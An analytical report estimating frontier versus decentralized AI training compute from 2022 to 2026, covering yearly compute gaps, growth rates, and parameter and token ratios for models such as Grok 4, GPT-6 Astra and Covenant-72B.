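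Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is the best-documented frontier run after PaLM. Meta reported training the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's benchmark method gives the same estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but Epoch used a range of 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP in its analysis of OpenAI's spending.

On these figures, the largest run of 2024 used a quarter less compute than the largest run of 2023. This may be an estimation error, since the Gemini figure is uncertain by much more than that. Developers also seem to have kept building larger models in 2024. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 between about May and September 2024, but the company released it in February 2025, so its compute appears under that year.

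### 2025: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP is twelve times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, and Grok 3 was the first model in the group's database to pass 1e26, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025)

Grok 4 followed in July. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5e26 FLOP, only 9% more than Grok 3. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said that it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. This fits the totals if reinforcement learning made up only about 1% of Grok 3's compute, because ten times as much would then add 9%. If the share was larger, either Grok 4 used more than 5e26 FLOP or Grok 3 used less than 4.6e26.

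There is another reason to treat the Grok 4 figure with caution. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. At full speed that much chip time would give:

246,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9e14 FLOP/s = 8.8e26 FLOP

A utilization of 30 to 50% would bring this down to between 2.6e26 and 4.4e26, so a total of 5e26 would require 57%. xAI could have reached 57% by doing part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The total may also be too high. Epoch AI warns that both the chip-hours and the FLOP figure depend largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague". Even at 2.6e26, Grok 4 would have used about seven times as much compute as the largest well-documented figure for a 2024 model.

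The published figures for GPT-4.5 are harder to reconcile. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4e25 FLOP, which the group inferred from benchmark scores. But in its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The smallest run in that range, at 30% utilization, comes to 9.2e25 FLOP, already above the benchmark figure. The largest, at 50%, comes to 7.1e26. Taking the middle of both ranges, 63,000 chips for 122 days at 40% utilization gives:

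63,000 × 9.9e14 × 0.4 × 122 × 86,400 = 2.6e26 FLOP

The hardware estimate is more believable, because the benchmark method underestimates the compute of a model that scores worse than others trained with the same amount, and GPT-4.5 was widely considered a disappointment. On the hardware estimate, GPT-4.5 used about twelve times as much compute as GPT-4 and about half as much as Grok 4, though the ranges overlap.

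### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered version of GPT up to GPT-4. Another 100-fold increase would have put GPT-5 at around 1e27 FLOP, according to Transformer. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

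Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become the cheaper way to improve a model. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, new reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning models made additional post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its hypothetical example, a developer using the new methods could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get an equally good model.

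Epoch AI thinks OpenAI ran out of time to apply its new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Post-training at that scale takes a lot of trial and error, and each experiment is slower and more expensive on a bigger model. Developers also have to design high-quality practice problems. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for users, although Epoch AI is unsure how much this influenced OpenAI's decision.

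Chips were scarce too. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst whom Transformer interviewed, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. OpenAI would have had to commit around half its chips to the run for three months while still serving users and running experiments, which You said would be "pretty irresponsible".

Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and the prediction held for OpenAI's next flagship model. It reasoned that post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large part of the total compute budget, after which a developer could not keep expanding it without a large increase in total compute. Some observers had instead taken GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as evidence that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. Grok 4 gave this view some support, since it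 was not clearly better than rivals that had used less compute.

Grok 4 used more training compute than either OpenAI model, so GPT-5 does not lower the 2025 figure. GPT-5 does show that the largest runs do not always produce the best models. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times the compute of GPT-4. Grok 4 had used about 24 times as much as GPT-4. OpenAI was not using less compute overall, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and most of that goes to experiments.

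### 2026: a floor and some inferences

Epoch AI's summary page still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but that line may be out of date. Although the page was edited recently enough to include a tool launched in September 2026, it lists the largest known data centre as having the computing capacity of 700,000 H100s, whereas Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard gave 1.5 million in November. Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP is therefore best treated as an approximate minimum for the largest run to date.

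GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably used more compute. *GPT6正式发布* (2026), from the Chinese business site 财经网, reports that it was OpenAI's largest training run to date and that its pretraining used over 100,000 GPUs at the company's Stargate site in Texas. *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), from the Chinese games site 3DM, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named the hardware as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell NVL72. The 100,000 figure must refer to individual GPUs, because an NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs and 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million, far more than any known data centre.

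That is enough for a rough estimate. In its study of training across several power plants, Epoch AI credits 3.7 million GPUs of this type with a combined 2e22 FLOP/s, or about 5.4e15 each, and assumes 30% utilization over 100 days. For 100,000 GPUs, the same assumptions give:

100,000 × 5.4e15 × 0.3 × 100 × 86,400 = 1.4e27 FLOP

The speed of 5.4e15 applies to 8-bit arithmetic. If OpenAI used 16-bit numbers throughout, the total would be half as large, about 7e26. The total also depends on the length of the run. Sixty days in 16-bit at 30% utilization would give 4e26, slightly below the Grok 4 floor, while 165 days in 8-bit at 40% would give 3e27. Post-training would add to any of these totals. A reasonable central estimate is 1e27, with an error of about threefold either way.

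One analyst estimates that the largest pretraining runs behind 2026 models used a similar amount of compute, about 1.3e27 FLOP, and thinks Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 probably came from one of these runs. The analyst assumed 200,000 H100s running at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization for three months. This was based on the electrical power a leading company probably had in late 2025, so the figure is an estimate of what such a company could have done. No developer has confirmed a run of that size.

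In late 2025, by contrast, You told Transformer that he did not expect a pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. His main reason was the shortage of chips, which has since eased. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, up from 386,000 a year earlier. At the speeds used above, 100,000 of the new GPUs equal about 270,000 H100s, or roughly 16% of that capacity. OpenAI could therefore have done a run of this size in 2026 and kept most of its capacity for other work. Whether GPT-6 Astra passed 1e27 depends on the number format and the length of the run.

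We have even less evidence about the training compute of the other leading models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that the group was testing Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, when they led its capability index, but good test scores are little help in estimating the training compute of reasoning models. It is also unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra involved a new pretraining run or only further training of GPT-6 Astra, and the same is true of the successive releases in the Claude 5 families.

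xAI's Grok 5 might have set the 2026 record, but xAI had not released it by early December. Elon Musk, who runs the company, originally planned to launch it in the first quarter. In April he said that xAI was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion, without saying which would become Grok 5, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). These sizes do not give a compute figure, because xAI has not said how many parameters are active for each token or how much text it is using.

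### What developers still disclose

Estimates of frontier training compute were already uncertain a year before 2026. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used more than 1e25 FLOP. It labeled only nine of the estimates high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It gave no figure for eight other models, all made by OpenAI or Google.

The record had smaller gaps before that. Epoch AI counted 70 notable new models from 2023 and had training compute for 44 of them. Its database also leaves out models that developers never announced, and it adds the others only on release, which can be months after training ends. Epoch AI thinks developers usually announce their largest models. If so, the series is more likely to have the right model for each year than the right amount of compute.

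Spending figures can't show how much compute a frontier run used, because companies rarely say how much of their compute goes into any one model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 research and training budget. They found shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published accounts before going public. Given this range, the size of a company's largest run would be uncertain by more than a factor of two even if its budget were known.

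### Growth of about fivefold a year

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth means a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch fitted a line to the five largest models at each point in time, and that line has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Over five years, growth at the low end of the interval multiplies compute by about 1,000, and growth at the high end multiplies it by about 7,800.

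Epoch AI's other growth estimates are similar. An earlier analysis, covering 2010 to May 2024, found that training compute grew four to five times a year, and its 2025 projection of large models used a rate of 4.6 times a year. Epoch AI used data on the largest models since 2018 when it split 4.2-fold annual growth into more chips, longer runs and faster chips. It attributes about 40% of that growth to the number of chips, or 48% for only the five largest models. Better utilization may have added about 10% a year, but Epoch AI had figures for just 22 models and left this out of its breakdown.

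The individual runs here fit the trend until 2025. The compute used by the largest run grew 200-fold from PaLM in April 2022 to Grok 4 in July 2025, or 5.1-fold a year. But it rose 20-fold from 2022 to 2023, fell slightly in 2024, and rose 13-fold in 2025, so comparing any single pair of years could be very misleading.

Whether the frontier kept up this pace in 2026 is less certain. If training compute had grown fivefold a year after Grok 4, a frontier run would have used about 3.3e27 FLOP by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is above the range estimated for that model. From PaLM to GPT-6 Astra, compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year if OpenAI's run used 1.4e27 FLOP, or 3.3 a year if it used 5e26.

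Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have had enough money for fivefold growth. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. It also estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that purchased compute grew about sixfold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI, but much of that compute serves users or runs experiments.

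Two of the sources of growth may be weakening. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, those runs will use a rising share of the new chips, which can't continue indefinitely. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that the overall trend could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could compensate by using more chips, either in larger clusters or by spreading a run over several clusters.

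## How large was the compute gap each year, and did it shrink?

The compute gap fell from about 20,000x in 2022 to about 630x in 2024 and has not clearly fallen since. The best estimates for 2025 and 2026 are higher, at about 1,700x and 2,100x, but the frontier figures for those years are so rough that the rise may be an estimation error.

### The yearly ratios

In the table's last column, the low end of each range pairs the smallest plausible frontier run with the largest plausible decentralized one, and the high end does the reverse.

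| Year | Largest frontier run (FLOP) | Largest decentralized run (FLOP) | Compute gap | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PaLM, 2.5e24 | GPT-JT, 1.3e20 | 20,000 | 1,300 to 20,000 |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | probably SWARM, 1e20 to 1e22 | no single figure | 5,000 to 500,000 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8e25 | INTELLECT-1, 6.0e22 | 630 | 630 to 830 |
| 2025 | Grok 4, 5e26 | Consilience 40B, 2.9e23 | 1,700 | 420 to 3,500 |
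| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, about 1e27 | Covenant-72B, 4.8e23 | 2,100 | 840 to 6,300 |

The 2022 gap could be much smaller than 20,000 times because GPT-JT was only a light fine-tune. An earlier volunteer project may have used as much as 2e21 FLOP. If it counts as the largest decentralized run of 2022, the gap that year was about 1,300 times, which is still twice the 2024 gap. Either way, the gap shrank between 2022 and 2024, by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 30.

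The range for 2023 is wide because that year's decentralized experiments have no token counts. No decentralized pretraining run seems to have reached 6e22 FLOP before INTELLECT-1, which puts the 2023 gap above 830x.

The 2024 figure is the most certain because Meta and Prime Intellect both published their parameter and token counts. The gap would be 830-fold if GPT-4o used 5e25 FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for it, or if Gemini 1.0 Ultra counted towards 2024, the year Google released it to the public.

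The 2025 gap depends on two uncertain compute estimates, one for Consilience and one for Grok 4. If Consilience used 6e23 FLOP, the upper limit of the published estimates, the gap was 830-fold. If Grok 4 also used only half of its estimated compute, the gap was 420-fold, but both estimates would have to be wrong.

Covenant-72B holds the 2026 record for decentralized training compute. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls Orion-100B the largest decentralized run ever announced. Orion-100B has 39% more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its run lasted only two days and used about 0.1% as much compute as Covenant-72B's.

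A larger run could still come to light. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans to train a much bigger model on the same part of the Bittensor network that had produced Covenant-72B. If that model had a trillion active parameters and trained on as many tokens as Covenant-72B, the run would use 6.6e24 FLOP and cut the 2026 gap to about 150 times. Nobody appears to have released a model from such a run by early December.

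### Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models

In early December 2026, Anthropic released rare information about its training runs. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each used less than 1e26 FLOP, and many used far less. The models below 1e26 FLOP included some that had advanced the state of the art, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training, as backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

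A model trained with 1e26 FLOP used only about 210 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. The 2026 gap could be larger, because it compares the largest runs and "most" leaves room for exceptions. The most likely exceptions are Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable. The analyst Vladimir Nesov estimated 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest runs of 2026 and had thought that Claude Mythos 5 was probably one of them. In his reply to backslashN, he used a figure of 3e26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5. The first figure is 2,700 times Covenant-72B's compute, and the second is 630 times.

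The disclosure doesn't directly cover GPT-6 Astra, which is OpenAI's model, and the reported number of GPUs still supports an estimate near 1e27. But that estimate and Nesov's higher one are both inferred from hardware, and Anthropic seems to have used much less compute on most of its models than outsiders assumed. The GPT-6 Astra estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

### Epoch AI's finding: 20-fold growth, but 1,000 times smaller

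In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier runs was growing about fivefold a year. It found that the largest decentralized runs still used 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4.

These findings are compatible because the gap was so large at the start. If decentralized compute grows 20-fold a year and frontier compute grows fivefold, the gap shrinks fourfold each year. At that rate, a 600,000-fold increase in decentralized compute takes about 4.4 years, during which the gap would shrink about 470-fold. Multiplying the remaining 1,000-fold gap by 470 gives a starting gap of close to half a million-fold.

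The figure of 1,000 is rounded. The three decentralized runs that Epoch AI was referring to used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP, so Grok 4 used about 830 times as much compute as the top of that range and 8,300 times as much as the bottom.

Epoch AI also compared computing speeds and found a smaller gap. It put the network that was then training Covenant-72B at 9e17 FLOP/s and a frontier data centre at about 3e20, roughly 300 times as fast. The first number is hard to square with what Lidin and colleagues report about the run. At 9e17 FLOP/s the network would have finished Covenant-72B in six days, but the batch size and the length of each round imply about 81 days of training. That works out to 6.8e16 FLOP/s:

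4.8e23 ÷ (81 × 86,400) = 6.8e16 FLOP/s

By this figure, the data centre was about 4,400 times as fast as the network. The 300-fold figure is probably much too small, because the developers' own account of the run is better evidence.

### How a tiny starting point raises the average

A 600,000-fold increase that ends at 6e23 FLOP must have started at about 1e18. A single H100 at 40% utilization does that much arithmetic in 42 minutes:

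1e18 ÷ (9.9e14 × 0.4) = 2,500 seconds

Large multiples are easy to achieve from such a low base. With today's hardware, one chip running for seven hours could beat a record of 1e18 FLOP tenfold. Beating Covenant-72B tenfold in the same 81 days would take about 170 participants at a time, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips.

The average is also sensitive to which run comes first and to the dates used. If the first run had used 1e19 FLOP, the increase would be 60,000-fold and the yearly rate about 12-fold, even with every later run unchanged. A 600,000-fold increase spread over five full years is about 14-fold a year.

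Most of this growth came before 2025. By November 2024, INTELLECT-1 had used about 60,000 times as much compute as the implied starting figure. That leaves tenfold growth for the following year, or about fivefold if Consilience used 2.9e23 FLOP.

### Has decentralized compute kept growing 20-fold a year?

It has not. From INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the largest decentralized run grew 7.9-fold in a little over 15 months, or 1.28 years:

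7.9^(1 ÷ 1.28) ≈ 5 times a year

If training compute had grown 20-fold a year, a run in March 2026 would have used about 2.8e24 FLOP, slightly more than PaLM used. Covenant-72B used about a sixth of the projected amount.

The table compares yearly growth over different periods. Except in the first row, each rate is calculated from only two runs and the time between their release dates.

| Period | Decentralized growth per year | Frontier growth per year |
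|---|---|---|
| Since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 20-fold | 5-fold |
| 2022 to 2024 | 22-fold (GPT-JT to INTELLECT-1) | 3.3-fold (PaLM to Llama 3.1 405B) |
| 2024 to 2026 | 5-fold (INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B) | 4.6-fold (Llama 3.1 405B to GPT-6 Astra) |
| 2022 to 2026 | 12-fold (GPT-JT to Covenant-72B) | 3.9-fold (PaLM to GPT-6 Astra) |

The 12-fold growth rate for the whole period is an average over two stretches with very different rates, and compute did not grow at exactly that rate between any two consecutive runs.

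The recent growth rate of fivefold a year depends on which runs are included and how they are dated. With Consilience included, compute grew about ninefold a year up to August 2025 and 2.4-fold a year after that. If Consilience used 6e23 FLOP, the first rate rises to about 25-fold a year, and Covenant-72B used less compute than Consilience. Most of the computing for Covenant-72B probably took place in 2025. If it finished around the end of that year, growth since INTELLECT-1 was about sevenfold a year.

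Growth rates estimated over short periods are uncertain, even with much more data. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Its estimate for the roughly two years since February 2022 was similar, at 4.4-fold a year, but the interval was 1.5 to 11.8.

The growth rate also falls each month that no larger decentralized run appears. If Covenant-72B is still the largest at the end of 2026, decentralized compute will have grown only 2.7-fold a year since INTELLECT-1.

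### Why the gap widened although both sides grew about fivefold a year

Between 2024 and 2026, decentralized and frontier runs grew at nearly the same yearly rate, but the gap widened from 630-fold to 2,100-fold. This happened because the largest decentralized run of 2026 came out in March and the largest known frontier run came out in September. Frontier developers had six more months to increase compute, and no larger decentralized run came out in that time.

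The compute gap between the largest known frontier and decentralized runs released up to each date has moved unevenly. When INTELLECT-1 came out in November 2024, the largest frontier run was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which used about 830 times as much compute. Grok 3 raised the ratio to 7,700 in February 2025, and Grok 4 raised it to 8,300 in July. Two larger decentralized runs then lowered it, Consilience to 1,700 in August and Covenant-72B to about 1,050 the following March. The release of GPT-6 Astra then doubled the ratio.

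The gap was somewhat larger in March 2026 than in November 2024. It shrank eightfold between July 2025 and March 2026, but xAI had widened it tenfold just before that period.

### The gap in operations and in years

The absolute difference in training compute between frontier and decentralized runs grew 400-fold, from 2.5e24 FLOP in 2022 to about 1e27 FLOP in 2026. The estimates show a small dip from 2023 to 2024, but it disappears if Gemini 1.0 Ultra counts towards 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference grew 15-fold even though the ratio of frontier to decentralized compute fell about thirtyfold.

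Nearly all of that increase came from frontier runs. Between 2025 and 2026, the compute of the largest frontier run grew by about 5e26 FLOP, more than 1,000 times the total compute of Covenant-72B.

The ratio can also be expressed as a time lag. At fivefold growth a year, frontier compute takes about 4.8 years to grow 2,100-fold. By the same calculation, decentralized runs were 6.2 years behind the frontier in 2022, 4.0 years in 2024 and 4.6 years in 2025.

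Decentralized runs seem to lag the frontier by less time in performance than in compute. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024, which puts it two or three years behind. Training data and methods have improved, so later developers can get more performance from the same compute.

### How much depends on the 2026 estimate

There is good evidence that the gap shrank up to 2024, but not for how much. Whether it has shrunk since then depends mainly on how much compute GPT-6 Astra used. The table shows the 2026 gap using the central estimate of that compute, half and double that estimate, and 3e26 FLOP, the figure Nesov used for Claude Fable 5.

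| Largest frontier run of 2026 (FLOP) | Gap in 2026 | Compared with 2025 (1,700) | Compared with 2024 (630) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3e26 | 630 | 64% smaller | about the same |
| 5e26 (half) | 1,050 | 39% smaller | 1.7 times as large |
| 1e27 (central estimate) | 2,100 | 21% larger | 3.3 times as large |
| 2e27 (double) | 4,200 | 2.4 times as large | 6.6 times as large |

The gap is about as likely to have widened as to have narrowed between 2025 and 2026. It widened if GPT-6 Astra's training used more than about 8.2e26 FLOP. The hardware-based estimate is 1.4e27 FLOP if the model was trained with 8-bit numbers and 7e26 FLOP if it was trained with 16-bit numbers, so the answer could depend on which format OpenAI used, which it has not made public.

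The gap is more likely to have widened since 2024. This holds whether the central estimate is halved or doubled. For the gap to be smaller than in 2024, the largest frontier run of 2026 would have to be below 3e26 FLOP, which is less than Grok 3, released in early 2025. That is unlikely given the reported size of OpenAI's cluster, but it can't be ruled out. If the GPT-6 Astra estimate is three times too high, the gap is about 700 times, barely above the 2024 level.

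## How do the gaps in parameters and training tokens compare with the gap in compute?

Decentralized runs have come much closer to frontier runs in parameters than in training tokens. Covenant-72B has a little under a fifth as many parameters as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B but was trained on a fourteenth as many tokens. Since 2024, developers of decentralized runs have used nearly all their extra compute to train larger models, while training text has stayed close to 1 trillion tokens.

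### Splitting the compute gap

Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so the 6 cancels when one run is divided by another:

compute ratio = parameter ratio × token ratio

This works for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Covenant-72B and Llama 3.1 405B are both dense:

- Parameters: 405 billion ÷ 72 billion = 5.6
- Tokens: 15.6 trillion ÷ 1.1 trillion = 14.2
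- Compute: 5.6 × 14.2 ≈ 80

The result is far below the compute gap for 2026 because Llama 3.1 405B came out in 2024. The model is still a useful fixed reference point because developers of later frontier models have not published both parameter and token counts. The table compares it with the three record decentralized runs since 2024. For 2022, the table compares PaLM with GPT-JT.

| Frontier run | Decentralized run | Parameter ratio | Token ratio | Compute ratio |
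|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | GPT-JT (2022) | 90 | 223 | 20,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 40.5 | 15.6 | 630 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Consilience 40B (2025) | 10.1 | 13.0 | 130 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Covenant-72B (2026) | 5.6 | 14.2 | 80 |

The token ratio for 2022 is so high partly because GPT-JT was a fine-tune. Among the pretraining runs, the parameter ratio fell sevenfold between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, while the token ratio barely changed.

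Frontier developers had done the opposite a few years earlier. Llama 3.1 405B has a quarter fewer parameters than PaLM but was trained on 20 times as many tokens, so the 15-fold increase in compute came entirely from the additional tokens.

Developers normally increase parameters and training tokens together. When Epoch AI considered how far INTELLECT-1's methods could scale, it assumed that a model eight times larger would use about 64 times as much compute, because the number of training tokens would also grow eightfold. Covenant-72B is 7.2 times larger than INTELLECT-1 but used about eight times as much compute. Under Epoch AI's assumption, it would have used 52 times as much, or 3.1e24 FLOP.

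Decentralized projects had good reason not to add more text at first, because INTELLECT-1 had already trained on 100 tokens per parameter, far more than the roughly 20 that the Chinchilla study found best for a fixed amount of compute. Covenant-72B trained on 15 tokens per parameter and Llama 3.1 405B on 39, so a decentralized project that now wants a much larger model will probably need much more text as well.

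### Mixture-of-experts models

Total parameter count is a poor way to compare models when some of them are mixture-of-experts models, because their compute depends on active parameters.

DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion parameters, nine times as many as Covenant-72B. Only 37 billion are active for any one token, about half as many as in Covenant-72B. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

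6 × 37,000,000,000 × 14,800,000,000,000 = 3.3e24 FLOP

DeepSeek v3 used about seven times as much compute as Covenant-72B, because it trained on 13 times as many tokens but with half as many active parameters. Counting all 671 billion of its parameters, instead of only the active ones, would give a ratio of 125.

Several other developers have disclosed enough to make the same calculation. Kimi K2 is a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Microsoft developed MAI-Base-1 into its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. Lockwood's *MAI-1* gives the parameter counts for MAI-Base-1, and Microsoft's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat*, gives 30 trillion tokens of training text. Epoch AI gives 288 billion active parameters and over 30 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which it called the largest model whose training details it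 knew.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Calculated FLOP | Compute relative to Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 | 1 |
| Marin | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18.75 trillion (planned) | 2.6e24 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0e24 | 6 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 | 7 |
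| MAI-Base-1 | 1 trillion | 35 billion | 30 trillion | 6.3e24 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8e25 | 80 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2 trillion | 288 billion | over 30 trillion | over 5.2e25 | over 109 |

Total parameter count is not a reliable indicator of training compute, even within this list. Kimi K2 has more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but used about a thirteenth of the compute. MAI-Base-1 is about the same size as Kimi K2 but used twice as much compute, almost entirely because Microsoft trained it on more text.

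A trillion-parameter model was planned on Bittensor in 2026. If it had 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2, and was trained on as many tokens as Covenant-72B, the run would use 2.1e23 FLOP. That is less than half the compute used for Covenant-72B, even though the model would have 14 times as many total parameters.

The record decentralized runs since 2024 have all trained dense models, which accounts for part of the token gap. The compute used for Covenant-72B could have trained a model with 23 billion active parameters, the same number as Marin, on 3.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.1 trillion. Marin trains on 792 Nvidia GPUs in 11 racks of 72, according to Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026). Covenant-72B had the equivalent of at least 135 GPUs on average, so Marin is using about six times as many chips over a similar period to train on 17 times as many tokens.

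Mixture-of-experts models also tend to perform better than dense models trained with the same compute. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that an earlier Marin mixture-of-experts model, with 129 billion parameters and 16 billion active, had a theoretical 6.7-fold speedup over the project's dense models and a 3.6-fold speedup on the project's actual chips. If DeepSeek v3 gained a similar advantage from its design, it was further ahead of Covenant-72B than the sevenfold difference in operations suggests.

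### Orion-100B and DiLoCoX-107B

Two decentralized projects have advertised models larger than Covenant-72B, but neither trained its model on much text.

Macrocosmos trained Orion-100B on 48 Nvidia A100 chips in five US data centres. Like Pluralis, it used pipeline parallelism. Its pipeline had 16 stages with one chip per stage, and it ran three copies of the pipeline.

Orion-100B processed about 9,000 tokens per second, and Macrocosmos stopped the run after 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At that speed, reaching Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken almost four years, even without pauses to synchronize the three copies. Cruz reports 28 training cycles of about ten steps each, for a total of about 280 steps, while Covenant-72B trained for about 165,000.

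Cruz describes Orion-100B as an early pretraining run meant to show that the system works, not as a complete training run. Orion was larger than Covenant only in its number of parameters, but TAO Daily wrote that Covenant had proved decentralized training could work at scale and that Orion had proved it could work at a larger scale.

A large token count can also be misleading. Between August 2025 and April 2026, Macrocosmos trained on almost 15 trillion tokens in total, nearly as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, but it spread them across more than 700 experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Together these experiments used about 1.4e23 FLOP, less than a third of Covenant-72B's compute. The average experiment used about 2e20 FLOP.

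In an older example, *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a low-communication training method on a 107-billion-parameter model, DiLoCoX-107B, using 160 GPUs in 20 machines. The model trained for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words. The paper does not state how many tokens the model processed, but its measurements allow a rough estimate.

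For comparison, Qi and colleagues measured ordinary training on the same network, which managed only 10.4 tokens per second because nearly all the time went into sending gradients. If two groups of machines exchange 107 billion numbers at 32 bits each, the transfer takes about 57 minutes at 1 gigabit per second:

107,000,000,000 × 32 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 3,424 seconds

At 10.4 tokens per second, each step would cover about 36,000 tokens, and 4,000 steps would cover about 140 million tokens, or roughly one pass through WikiText-103. If all 20 machines exchanged separately, the total would be about double. The run would have used between 9e19 and 1.7e20 FLOP, about as much as GPT-JT in 2022.

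This estimate depends on how the transfers shared the network, but a much larger total would not change the ranking. At 4 million tokens per step, a common batch size for large models, the run would have trained on 16 billion tokens and used 1.0e22 FLOP, about 2% of Covenant-72B's compute.

The model's prediction error also suggests that it was trained on too little text to benefit from its size. After 4,000 steps with DiLoCoX, the error was 4.20 for the 107-billion-parameter model and 4.27 for one with 1.3 billion parameters. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the errors are not strictly comparable, but an 80-fold increase in size would normally reduce the error much more.

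DiLoCoX-107B doesn't count as a decentralized run because the researchers simulated the slow network in software. 0G, which co-developed the method, acknowledges this in its blog post *DiLoCoX* and calls the training a proof of concept. The post's comparison table lists 107 billion parameters for DiLoCoX-107B and 72 billion for Covenant-72B, but omits training tokens. 0G says it is retraining the model on more data and will release the result.

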